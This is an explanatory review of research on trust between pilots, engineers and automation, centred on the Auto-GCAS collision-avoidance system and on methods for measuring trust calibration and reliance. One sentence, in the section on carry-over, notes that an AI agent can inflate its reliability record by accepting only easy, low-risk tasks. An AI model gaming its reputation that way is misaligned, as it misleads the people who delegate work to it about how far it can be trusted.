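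Niedober and colleagues conclude that the engineers understood what pilots wanted. Level 7 was the pilots' most common answer and the engineers' most common prediction, but more than half of the engineers' predictions were for some other level. If every engineer had assumed that pilots felt the same way they did, 80% would have predicted level 7, and the group's predictions would have been more accurate.

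Level 7 is also close to what Auto-GCAS does. Both groups knew the system well and had seen it succeed, so many may have chosen level 7 because it described something they already accepted. They could therefore have agreed because they knew the same system, even if the engineers had learned nothing in particular about how pilots think. Asking about a system that did not yet exist would have been a harder test.

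Niedober and colleagues first suggest that the groups' regard for each other "could be" a key factor in the engineers' correct predictions, but later write that mutual respect "played a key role" in the groups' common understanding. The evidence supports only the more cautious wording. Nearly everyone in the study reported good relationships, so there were few or no engineers who thought poorly of the pilots, and the researchers could not check whether such engineers made worse predictions.

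### Healthy scepticism

The engineers withheld trust until they had the data. The pilots had a similar attitude, and both groups called it "healthy skepticism". The pilots said it was an essential part of their training and helped them adjust their trust as they learned how the system behaved. Eleven pilots marked their trust on a graph against the system's capability. They tended to start by trusting the system too little and to end up trusting it slightly less than they thought it deserved. The engineers' marks showed a similar pattern.

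Koltai and colleagues suggest that pilots may have remained cautious because they feared the consequences of trusting the system too much, had too little experience of it, or kept habits they learned at test pilot school, but the study could not separate these explanations. Caution due to inexperience should fade with more flying, while caution due to training may last.

Whether such caution is healthy depends on the pilot's job. Test pilots are there to find faults, so trusting a new system slightly too little does little harm. Ordinary pilots with the same doubts might turn the system off and lose its protection when they need it.

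### The argument over the chevrons

The liveliest disagreement was about two arrowhead-shaped symbols on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. These chevrons appear at the left and right edges of the display when Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision. They move towards each other and meet as the automatic pull-up begins, which Koltai and colleagues place at 1.5 seconds.

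Supporters said the chevrons showed pilots what was about to happen and gave them a chance to manoeuvre themselves first. Opponents feared pilots would use the chevrons to judge how much lower they could safely go. Developmental test pilots, who help to get a system working, typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while operational test pilots, who judge whether it suits real missions, typically wanted them on. Both sides were pilots with direct experience of the system, so a project that treats "the operators" as having a single view could easily miss such a dispute.

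The opponents had some reason to worry. Three of the 15 pilots said Auto-GCAS would change the way pilots fly, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower because of it. The designers meant the system to leave pilots' flying unchanged and to save them only when they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. A pilot who flies lower because he expects the system to save him is misusing it. Competitive fighter pilots may be especially tempted to do this, since their culture encourages them to use every tool they have.

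In the earlier version of the pilot paper, Koltai and colleagues wrote that three participants said the system would change the way "they" fly, which seems to mean the participants themselves. The final version refers to pilots in general, so it is unclear whether the three admitted to a change in their own flying or predicted one in other people's.

Koltai and colleagues propose an experiment that could help settle the argument about the chevrons. Some pilots would fly an Auto-GCAS simulation with chevrons and others without, and the researchers would compare how low each group flew. They would also measure the pilots' trust, sense of risk and attitudes to safety.

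### Rumours, pride and combat

The researchers found false beliefs about Auto-GCAS in their interviews and fieldwork. Some people had heard that it did not work, apparently because aircraft had crashed, but none of those aircraft had the system. Some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown something else. Koltai and colleagues blame the military's heavy use of acronyms, the similar names of different systems, the programme's long history and perhaps rumours spread by its opponents. A pilot with such beliefs might distrust Auto-GCAS because of another system's faults, and improving Auto-GCAS would do little to change that.

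Pride was another obstacle. Nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died in controlled flight into terrain, yet they tended to describe Auto-GCAS as a benefit to the fighter community and not as something they needed themselves. The two versions of the paper differ here too. In the earlier one, Koltai and colleagues report that pilots said they wouldn't need the system because they were good enough without it. In the final version, they report only that pilots didn't mention how it would improve their own safety. Either attitude could lead a pilot to turn the system off, but saying that one doesn't need it is much stronger evidence of pride than not mentioning its personal benefit.

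Some people in the Air Force went further and held that such crashes "weed out the weak". On this view, good pilots don't crash, so there is little reason to spend money on saving the others. This belief helps explain why supporters of Auto-GCAS also promoted it as a combat aid. Doing so was risky, because a pilot who hears that the system will make him better in combat may be more inclined to use it to fly lower.

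Test pilots also told the researchers that they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did. The same pilots had rated the Auto-GCAS engineers and managers highly for competence and honesty. Evidently they respected the engineers' work but still wanted to hear from someone who would have to fly with it. Koltai and colleagues add that conflicting agendas can create mistrust between groups.

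Several pilots contrasted an older generation that flew "by the seat of your pants" with a younger "Nintendo" generation at ease with automation. They expected some older pilots, including those now in administrative jobs, to be the slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. If they were right, some of the strongest doubts would come from the people who decide whether to buy such systems. The researchers did not test this, and the test pilots' view of their seniors may be just a stereotype.

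### What about the managers?

Koltai and colleagues and Niedober and colleagues both said that further papers would cover the managers, and Niedober and colleagues also promised an analysis across the three groups. Their papers show how pilots and engineers regarded the managers, but not what the managers thought in return. The papers therefore don't show whether managers could predict what pilots wanted, or whether they worried about the same faults.

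*Human-Machine Trust Research* (Lyons, 2015), a set of presentation slides, briefly summarises findings from all three groups. Lyons's list of things that encouraged trust includes avoiding nuisance activations, reliability, experience, familiarity and reliance on data. It also includes emotional ties to airmen who had died, which the papers on pilots and engineers do not list as a source of trust. The concerns include the chevrons, rumours, pilot culture and attitudes carried over from earlier systems. Lyons does not say which group raised which point, so none can be attributed specifically to the managers.

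Later researchers cite "Trust of a military automated system in an operational context" (Ho, Sadler, Hoffmann, Lyons and Johnson, *Military Psychology*, 2017) for the three-group finding. Readers can easily confuse it with *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), which reports the first year of a separate study of F-16 pilots. Lachance writes that Ho's original study sampled test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots, but does not say how many were in each group. The *Military Psychology* paper presumably draws on some or all of these people.

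The hopeful claim about mutual understanding and trust comes from a second-hand summary of that paper by Hobbs and colleagues, which is only a few sentences long. They do not say how many managers were questioned, what they were asked or how mutual understanding was measured. They also state the causal claim without the caution that Koltai and colleagues attached to the pilots' data.

The summary also puts events in a different order from the engineer paper. Niedober and colleagues suggest that respect between pilots and engineers helped them understand each other, while Hobbs and colleagues say understanding came first and produced trust between people. Both could easily have happened over a 30-year project, and interviews held only in its last few years could not show which came first.

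## How are shared understanding and trust calibration measured?

The Auto-GCAS researchers used survey answers, interviews and marks on a graph to judge what pilots and engineers understood. More systematic methods exist, but none gives direct access to what someone thinks. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* explains that researchers end up with their own model of another person's mental model. They can discover only what they think to ask about, and their questions may change the answers. For example, a pilot who has to rate how trustworthy a system is may start to doubt it.

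### Comparing what people know

One common approach is to compare how people connect the main concepts in a task. The researcher chooses the concepts, and each participant rates how closely every pair is related. The list has to be short, because 20 concepts make 190 pairs. A program such as Pathfinder then turns the ratings into a network. Pathfinder usually drops the direct link between two concepts if an indirect route connects them through more closely related pairs. Suppose an engineer and a pilot give these invented ratings, where 1 means closely related and 9 means unrelated.

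| Pair of concepts | Engineer | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Map error and early pull-up | 2 | 7 |
| Early pull-up and switching the system off | 2 | 2 |
| Map error and switching the system off | 5 | 5 |

The engineer's network loses the link between map errors and switching off, because the route through early pull-ups has two steps of 2. The pilot's network loses the link between map errors and early pull-ups, because the route through switching off has steps of 5 and 2. The networks share only one of their three distinct links, although the engineer and the pilot disagreed on only one rating. The pilot apparently hasn't connected early pull-ups with map errors.

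Comparing these two networks tests agreement. To test accuracy, the researcher has to compare each network with a correct one, which may be hard to identify. Engineers can check from flight data whether map errors cause early pull-ups, but pilots know more about why they switch the system off, so neither group's network would be a fair standard for the whole subject.

The links in such a network have no labels. A pilot and an engineer might both rate the chevrons on the head-up display as closely related to low flying, one because the chevrons warn pilots who are too low and the other because they tempt pilots to go lower. A concept map would reveal the difference because participants draw the links themselves and label each one with its meaning. Researchers can compare maps with each other for agreement or with a reference map for accuracy. Scoring concept maps takes more judgement than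 scoring unlabelled networks because someone has to decide whether two differently worded links mean the same thing.

Card sorting is quicker, which matters with busy test pilots. Each person gets a set of cards with the concepts written on them and groups those that seem to belong together. The piles show how people categorise things, but not what they think causes what. Card sorting normally tests agreement, and it can test accuracy only where one way of sorting is correct.

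The scoring can also overstate agreement. Suppose two people each sort ten cards into five piles of two and have no pile in common. Of the 45 possible pairs of cards, each person has put five together, so the two disagree about ten pairs and agree about the other 35, which both kept apart. A researcher who counted all the pairs would report 78% agreement.

Specialists don't need to know all the same things, so the review also describes measures that allow for different roles. A researcher can test each person only on what their role requires, or check whether at least one person knows each important fact. The second measure suits a close team better than it suits pilots and engineers, because an engineer's knowledge that the map is poor in a certain valley won't help a pilot who is already flying through it.

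Another approach is to compare judgements during a task. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Most participants first judged whether conditions were safe, and all then judged the proposed landing path. A simulated AI made the same judgements separately, and participants learned its recommendation about the path before making a final decision. The AI was always right about the path in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, with 90 participants in each phase. Anyone who agreed with the AI when it was always right was also accurate, but someone who always agreed with it in the other phase would have been wrong 40% of the time.

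These checks measure what people know about the present situation, which depends on their mental models and on whether they were paying attention. According to the review, researchers often confuse this knowledge with mental models.

The easiest way to measure shared understanding is to ask people whether they understand each other. This measures perceived understanding, which can be high when real agreement is low. The review describes a study by Hanna and Richards in which people who reported better shared mental models with a virtual teammate also trusted it more. People who trust a teammate probably tend to assume that they understand each other, so part of the correlation may come from the use of self-reports. A study of pilots and engineers would have the same problem if it relied on self-reports.

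### Predicting another group's answers

In cross-group prediction, one group answers questions and another group predicts the answers. This tests how accurately the second group understands the first, rather than the machine. For example, an engineer who correctly predicts that most pilots hold a false belief about the system scores well, even though the two groups disagree. The closest measure in team research is inter-positional accuracy, which tests how much people know about one another's jobs. Cross-group prediction has the advantage that the groups don't need to have worked together.

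The wording of a prediction question can affect how well engineers seem to understand pilots. Niedober and colleagues compared the share of engineers who predicted that pilots would choose automation level 7 with the share of pilots who did, about 64%. If every engineer had known the pilots' answers exactly and named the most common one, 100% of engineers would have predicted level 7. The two shares would have differed by about 36 percentage points even though no engineer was mistaken. It would be better to ask engineers what percentage of pilots will choose each level. An engineer who answered 50% for level 7 would then be about 14 percentage points too low.

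Researchers also need to know how well people would predict another group's answers by assuming that everyone thinks as they do. If pilots and engineers agreed on eight of ten questions, an engineer who repeated his own answers would predict eight of the pilots' answers correctly. Only the other two questions would show whether he understood how pilots differ from him. A good test therefore includes plenty of questions on which the groups are likely to disagree, and asks each group to predict the other's answers. Niedober and colleagues report only the engineers' predictions.

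### How much can 15 people establish?

Twelve of the 15 Auto-GCAS engineers (80%) chose level 7 for themselves. If they were a random sample of a much larger group of similar engineers, the 95% confidence interval for that group would be about 55% to 93%, using Wilson's method, which works better with small samples than the usual textbook formula. If the pilots' 64% was nine out of 14, their interval is about 39% to 84%. The two intervals overlap so much that the survey can't show whether engineers in general would accept more automation than pilots.

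A larger sample would narrow the interval, but only slowly. If 48 out of 60 engineers had chosen level 7, the interval would still run from about 68% to 88%. There may also not be 60 engineers who know the system well.

Small samples are even less useful for finding out whether understanding and trust are correlated. If a researcher measured both in 15 people and found a correlation of 0.5, which would be fairly strong for research of this kind, the 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to about 0.8.

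These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for bias in who took part. If the 15 engineers were the only ones of interest, the result would have no sampling error, but it would describe only them.

### Questionnaires about trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use them. The most popular is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system". Many researchers reverse the ratings of the negative statements and average all 12 into one trust score.

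Scharowski and colleagues advise reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. Jian and colleagues had treated the two as opposites, which would justify a single score, because they found an almost perfect negative correlation between them. Scharowski and colleagues tested this idea with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car behaving well or badly. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but far from perfect. A statistical model that separated them fitted the answers better than one that combined them, although it still failed to meet one of the three standards of fit that the researchers relied on.

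Two people with very different attitudes can also get the same combined score. Suppose one pilot averages 6 on the trust statements and 6 on the distrust statements, perhaps because he has seen the system work well over desert and badly in valleys. Another averages 3 for trust and 1.8 for distrust because he has barely formed an opinion. Both get a combined score of 4.33. The first pilot may need an explanation of what goes wrong in valleys, while the second may only need to fly with the system.

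*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a more favourable account of the scale. In each of its first two studies, 270 people read a description of an AI application. Those who read about a better or more honest system gave it higher scores, and people with higher scores were more willing to use the system. The paper also offers a three-statement version that researchers can use repeatedly without interrupting a task for long. These results conflict with the finding of Scharowski and colleagues less than they might seem to, because the combined score can separate good systems from bad ones while still mixing trust with distrust. The answers in the first study also fell into two groups. However, the participants were reading about systems and stating intentions, so the results don't show that the scale predicts what people do with a real machine.

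Critics have found other faults with the scale. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, point out that it mixes statements about the system's trustworthiness with statements about the person's own trust, and includes one about familiarity, even though people can trust a system they don't know or distrust one they know well. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, note that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published full statements, without reporting how they got from one to the other. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias matters most when someone treats an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that pilots trust a system, and less when someone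 compares two versions of the system, provided that it affects both equally.

Some newer questionnaires are designed to measure trust and distrust separately. Kopka et al. (2025) developed one for health advice from AI, with separate statements about what people think and how they feel.

Even a good questionnaire can miss changes in trust if people fill it in only once. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants used an automated aid in a memory test and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. A trial's outcome significantly affected how they adjusted their trust.

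Trust scores may also stay the same when researchers expect them to change. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, gave 22 Army drone operators a simulated aid for finding targets. The aid was 90% accurate for some operators and 70% accurate for others, but the two groups did not differ clearly in trust. Perhaps the operators didn't notice the difference in accuracy, or didn't care about it. The study was also so small that it could easily have missed a real difference.

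### What the Auto-GCAS graph measured

A high trust score doesn't show whether the trust is deserved. To measure calibration, the Auto-GCAS study used a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line marked the points where the two were equal. People marked one point for when they first encountered the system and another for the present. A mark above the line counted as too much trust and a mark below it as too little.

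Niedober and colleagues label the horizontal axis as the system's capability, or trustworthiness. Koltai and colleagues call it the system's "perceived capability", which is more accurate because the people marking the graph supplied both coordinates. The distance from the line therefore shows how far a person's trust differs from their own opinion of the system, not from what the system can really do.

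The two are connected by a simple equation. If *T* is trust, *P* is the capability that the person perceives and *C* is the real capability, all measured on the same scale, then

*T* − *C* = (*T* − *P*) + (*P* − *C*).

The left side is the calibration error. The graph measures only the first term on the right and leaves out the person's error about the system. The invented figures below show how much this omission can matter.

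| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived capability *P* | 90 | 60 |
| Trust *T* | 85 | 60 |
| Real capability *C* | 60 | 90 |
| Distance shown on the graph, *T* − *P* | −5 | 0 |
| Real mismatch, *T* − *C* | +25 | −30 |

Pilot A trusts the system far too much but looks slightly cautious, while Pilot B trusts it far too little but looks perfectly calibrated. Pilots and engineers mostly fell just below the line, which is good evidence that they saw themselves as cautious, but not that their trust was close to the right level.

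The graph has other weaknesses. The printed line showed participants the ideal answer, and people who value "healthy skepticism" might put themselves just below it. Participants also marked their earlier trust from memory, after they had seen the system succeed. A single mark can't show that someone trusts one part of a system more than another. When predicting the pilots' marks, one engineer avoided this problem by drawing two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission.

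Niedober and colleagues found that the engineers' predictions for pilots were consistent with the pilots' own marks. This suggests the engineers knew how pilots would describe their trust, but it can't show that either group was right about the aircraft.

Using test results for the horizontal coordinate would fix the main fault, but test results are only estimates. If a system completed 100 test recoveries without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

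It's also unclear how much trust would match a given level of performance. Schlicker and colleagues argue that trustworthiness depends partly on a person's own standards. In their example, a novice doctor might consider a diagnostic system trustworthy at 85% accuracy because it does better than he would, while an expert might require 95%, so no single 45-degree line of trust against performance could be right for both. They also distinguish accurate assessments from justified ones. A pilot who has read every test report may reasonably trust a system that has an undiscovered fault. His trust would be badly calibrated, but improving it would require finding the fault rather than retraining him.

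### Counting when people rely on a system

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the system's advice. Another is the switch fraction, the share in which they change their first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's answer, as a share of the gap between that answer and their first estimate. If they first estimate 100, the system suggests 200 and they settle on 150, the weight is 0.5.

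None of these measures shows whether people were right to follow the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Many of them distinguished over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose a system gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80. The person can only accept or reject the advice, so rejecting it produces the right answer if the advice is wrong and a wrong answer if the advice is right. The table gives over-reliance as a share of the 20 cases with wrong advice and under-reliance as a share of the 80 cases with right advice.

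| What the person does | Advice accepted | Correct decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
| Accepts 80% at random | 80 | 68 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Accepts 70 right and 5 wrong | 75 | 85 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |

A person can seem perfectly calibrated because he accepts 80% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time, but still decide badly if he accepts at random. Out of 100 answers, he would on average accept 64 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and correctly reject only four. That makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if he had accepted everything.

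The example shows why Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in a system's capability. If acceptance is used as a measure of trust, a rough measure of resolution is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice. This is zero for the first two people, who accept right and wrong advice equally often. For the third, it is 87.5% minus 25%, or 62.5 percentage points. He accepts slightly less advice than the system's overall reliability would suggest, but most of the advice he rejects is wrong.

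His advantage depends on how often he finds the right answer after rejecting wrong advice. Many tasks have several possible wrong answers, so spotting the system's mistake doesn't tell him the right one. If he found the right answer in only half of the 15 cases in which he rejected wrong advice, he would average 77.5 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 he would get by always accepting the system's advice. To beat 80, he needs to be right in more than two-thirds of those 15 cases.

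One of the two errors may also do much more harm than the other. Suppose that rejecting right advice does ten times as much harm as accepting wrong advice. The third person's errors would then do 105 units of harm (ten rejections at 10 each and five acceptances at 1 each), while accepting everything would do only 20. A pilot with poor resolution may therefore be safer leaving a crash-prevention system on.

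Published error rates need careful reading because researchers don't always use the same denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help (under-reliance), and AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. That 1.7% is a share of all those cases, including ones in which the advice was also right. If the advice had been wrong in only 5% of them, the teams would have followed about a third of the wrong advice. The averages also hide a large difference between situations, since under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI supported a team's wrong answer.

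Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing them the advice. This lets researchers distinguish reliance from coincidental agreement, since a person who already had the right answer didn't need the system to reach it. They can then calculate how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong. But 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, who may behave differently from professionals.

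The procedure would be hard to use with a collision-avoidance system. A pilot can't first show whether he would have hit the ground and then accept or reject the recovery. His main decision is usually whether to leave the system on for a whole flight, so he relies on it for every dive or for none. To measure his resolution, researchers would have to check, most safely in a simulator, whether he turned it off mainly for the kinds of flying in which it worked badly.

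Counting decisions has a more basic limit too, because it can't distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. A pilot who leaves a system on only because regulations require it would be counted as trusting it.

### Why managers need different questions

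A manager may never use the system but may still decide whether hundreds of other people will. Researchers then can't count how often he accepts or rejects its advice. He may make only one important decision about the system, and a single approval isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

A trust questionnaire written for operators may not measure the same thing in a manager who never uses the system. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) found that people's answers fell into two dimensions before they used a product and three afterwards, so its final questionnaire has different versions for the two stages. The study tested consumer goods, and military managers may be different. Still, a manager who never flies with the system stays in something like the first stage, while a test pilot soon moves to the second. If both answered the same questions and the manager scored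 5 and the pilot 4, researchers couldn't safely conclude that the manager trusted the system more.

Managers also depend on what others tell them. Schlicker and colleagues describe how one person's assessment of a system becomes evidence for the next person. If an engineer writes a test report and a senior pilot recommends the system, the manager judges the system partly by how much he trusts them. His rating of it may therefore largely reflect his trust in his staff. Researchers who want to know whether trust in people affects trust in the system need to ask about the two separately, or they may measure the same opinion twice.

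Scharowski and colleagues warn that changing a scale's wording can change what it measures, so researchers should retest the scale if they replace "I am confident in the system" with a statement about approving the system for the fleet. Retesting usually takes hundreds of people, and a programme may have only a dozen managers.

It would be more practical to ask managers about particular decisions, such as whether they would approve the system for every aircraft or only for a trial, whether they would let pilots turn it off, and how many nuisance activations in 1,000 flights would make them withdraw it. Pilots could say how many would make them switch it off, and engineers could predict both numbers. If managers would tolerate ten and pilots only two, the answers would reveal a disagreement that an average trust score could easily hide.

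## Does trust among people carry over to the system?

Hobbs and colleagues describe how mutual understanding produced trust between people, which then led to greater trust in the automation. Either step could fail. A pilot who learns that a manager badly needs a good test result before the budget review understands him better, but may believe his assurances less. A pilot may also think highly of an engineer and still doubt that her latest software is ready.

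Hobbs and colleagues don't explain how trust would pass from a person to a machine. It could happen in several ways. Some would make a pilot's trust more accurate, while others would only increase it.

### How carry-over could happen

Pilots may judge a system by its makers' reputation before they have flown with it, as some of the Auto-GCAS test pilots said they had. Hobbs and colleagues, citing a review by Hoff and Bashir, add that people may at first trust a system more if it has a good reputation, but less if they are experts in the task it takes over. Both could apply to fighter pilots, who have years of practice at avoiding the ground.

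Makers can also earn a good reputation on work that differs from the task at hand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an AI agent's public record of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Similarly, engineers who have built excellent autopilots for level flight have given pilots little evidence that they can automate a 5 g pull-up close to the ground.

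Distrust of people might carry over to the system too. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* discusses cockpit systems that would monitor the pilot's body, and predicts that trust will depend partly on whether pilots think the system has a legitimate claim to their physiological data. A pilot who fears that commanders will use his heart rate against him might reject such a system even if it works perfectly.

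Mutual understanding could also raise trust by improving the system. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) argues that testing prototypes with people early gives designers feedback that leads to more robust systems, which operators will actually use. The Auto-GCAS nuisance budget came from work of this kind. A pilot who benefits from this work trusts the aircraft more because it behaves better, even if he has no opinion of the engineers.

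Groups that get on well may find it easier to explain the system to each other. Pilots who respect the engineers may ask more questions and believe the answers, and engineers who don't fear a hostile reaction may be franker about what the system can't do. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (Schroepfer, Schauffel and colleagues, 2023) describes a project on robots that inspect ships, in which the roboticists could brief the other groups on each robot's abilities. The paper reports that repeated briefings and debriefings led to better-calibrated trust, but gives no measurements.

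Finally, people may rely on a colleague's experience instead of their own. Schroepfer and colleagues give the example of an observer who sees a robot moving erratically. He might take this for a fault, but if the operator looks calm, he may conclude that the robot is behaving normally. This tells him something useful if the operator knows the robot well, but if the operator is calm only because he hasn't noticed the movement, they are both wrong.

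### Could the system's success explain it instead?

Trust in the system could also lead to trust in the engineers, because pilots have good reason to think well of people who built a system that works. A survey at the end of a successful project would then find that pilots who trusted the system also trusted the engineers, even if their opinion of the engineers had never affected their trust in the system. The same pattern could appear if some pilots are more trusting in general, since they may readily trust both people and machines.

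These explanations lead to different predictions. Researchers could test them by measuring trust in people separately from trust in the system, once before the first flight and several times afterward.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The makers' reputation sets initial trust | Pilots who think well of the makers trust the system more before they have used it, and the difference shrinks as they fly |
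| Engineers who understand pilots build a better system | Pilots who have never met the engineers trust the improved system just as much |
| Explanations travel more easily | Pilots close to the engineers know more facts about the system, and trust it less where it is weak |
| Colleagues' experience stands in for one's own | Trust changes after a colleague reports a good or bad flight, and changes more if the pilot trusts that colleague |
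| Success makes the makers look good | Opinions of the makers rise after good flights and fall after bad ones |
| Some people are more trusting | The same pilots also trust unrelated people and machines |

An experiment would separate the effects of reputation and success more clearly. Researchers could give pilots either good or poor software and, independently, tell them that either an admired team or an unknown one had built it. If pilots with the same software trusted it more when they believed the admired team had built it, reputation must have raised their trust. If pilots with the good software came to think better of whichever team they believed had built it, the software's success had improved that team's reputation. The same experiment could easily show both effects.

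### What other people's opinions do to trust

One experiment comes fairly close to this design, although it used the opinions of people in general rather than the reputation of the makers. In *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, de Vries and Midden asked Dutch students to act as dispatchers, sending cars across London by the quickest route. Each student used four route planners that looked identical but supposedly worked differently. The students learned that a majority of other people endorsed two of the planners and only a minority endorsed the other two. Within each pair, one planner consistently favoured main roads and the other picked at random from a set of routes. The students didn't know London's traffic well enough to judge whether a route was fast. They rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7 before and after using it.

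Before use, students trusted the planners with majority support much more. After use, this difference had disappeared for the planners that favoured main roads, but it remained for those that chose at random. (The paper gives the number of participants as 24, but most of its statistics imply 32.) *Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (de Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) reports three experiments in which consistent behaviour, but not inconsistent behaviour, likewise outweighed other people's opinions. These experiments measured trust both by ratings and by how many credits people staked on the result.

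De Vries and Midden explain this with a theory from research on persuasion. People start with simple rules, such as "the majority is always right", and examine the evidence more closely when a decision matters to them. A clear pattern in the evidence can replace the rule, but if the evidence looks random, people fall back on what others think.

The students' trust came to depend less on other people's opinions and more on the pattern in the planner's routes, but the experiment doesn't show that their trust became more accurate. The pattern wasn't evidence that the planner was good, since a planner that always prefers main roads might always be slow.

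Software engineers also seem to consider where a product came from. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) describes studies by Alarcon and colleagues in which developers trusted human-written patches (corrections to a program) more than machine-generated ones. Other experiments have linked developers' judgements of code to its readability and its source's reputation. These findings are closer to the claim that trust in people carries over to the system, because the source made the product. But preferring human work in general is different from trusting a particular engineer whose job one has come to understand.

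### When the person and the machine disagree

Other experiments give people conflicting advice from a person and a machine. They test only indirectly whether trust carries over, because trusting the person gives people a reason to reject the machine. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) mentions a real case from 2002, when a Russian passenger jet collided with a cargo plane. The automated systems on board had told one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The first pilot obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

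Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, asked 40 people to choose a route for a military convoy. A human aid recommended a route, and an automated map provided information that could point to a different one. The danger of attack varied across three scenarios. In the most dangerous one, participants followed the human less often, which suggests that they relied more on the map. However, participants reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each.

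Pearson and colleagues gave a version of this task to 126 students, who each made one decision online. The map showed past bomb sites and areas of insurgent activity, which implicitly favoured one of three routes. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended another. Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, with trust rising by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk. Perceived risk made no significant difference to their trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less (−0.25), although the workload questionnaire was unreliable.

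These results seem to contradict those of Lyons and Stokes, but the two teams measured different things. Lyons and Stokes set the level of risk and observed choices, while Pearson and colleagues asked students how risky the task felt and how much they trusted each source. In a companion paper on the same students, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues found no significant difference in how often students followed the officer and the map. The published averages don't show which source the students trusted more, because Pearson's two papers report the same figures for different measures.

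The students who were generally more trusting gave higher trust ratings to both the officer (0.50) and the map (0.33). The officer had nothing to do with making the map and gave conflicting advice, so the students had no reason to let their opinion of one raise their opinion of the other. A survey of pilots could similarly find that those who trust the engineers more also trust the engineers' system more, simply because some pilots are more trusting in general.

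Professionals may also respond differently from students. *Leading the Convoy* reports results on the same task from 29 members of special operations forces, whose average age was 38. They were significantly more likely than the students to choose the route that neither the officer nor the map recommended. They also found the task less risky and less demanding. If experienced pilots rely on their own judgement as readily, other people's opinions may affect them less than experiments with undergraduates suggest.

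### Learning from a colleague

The closest laboratory equivalent to a manager is a passive user, someone who depends on a technology that another person controls. In *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems* (2015), Montague, Lee and Xu had pairs share a computer. One person, chosen at random, had the keyboard and joystick, while the other could only watch and talk. The active users' trust depended more on their own dispositions, such as how anxious computers made them. The passive users' trust depended more on how the pair worked together and how the active user handled the computer. Managers usually have even less contact with the system, so their trust may depend at least as much on their colleagues.

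Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, turned the idea of learning from a colleague into a mathematical model, which they call trust inference and propagation. It gives each person two running totals for a machine, one for good experience (*α*) and one for bad (*β*). The person's expected trust is

*α*/(*α* + *β*),

so someone with totals of 6 and 4 has an expected trust of 0.6. When people use the machine themselves, its successes add to *α* and its failures add to *β*. When they hear from a colleague instead, the totals change as follows:

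new *α* = old *α* + *g* × *c* × max(0, *r* − *t*)

new *β* = old *β* + *h* × *c* × max(0, *t* − *r*)

*t* is the listener's own trust in the machine, *r* is the trust the colleague reports, and *c* is the listener's trust in the colleague, all between 0 and 1. The numbers *g* and *h* measure how strongly the listener responds to good and bad reports. Only one total changes at a time, because only one of the two differences can be positive.

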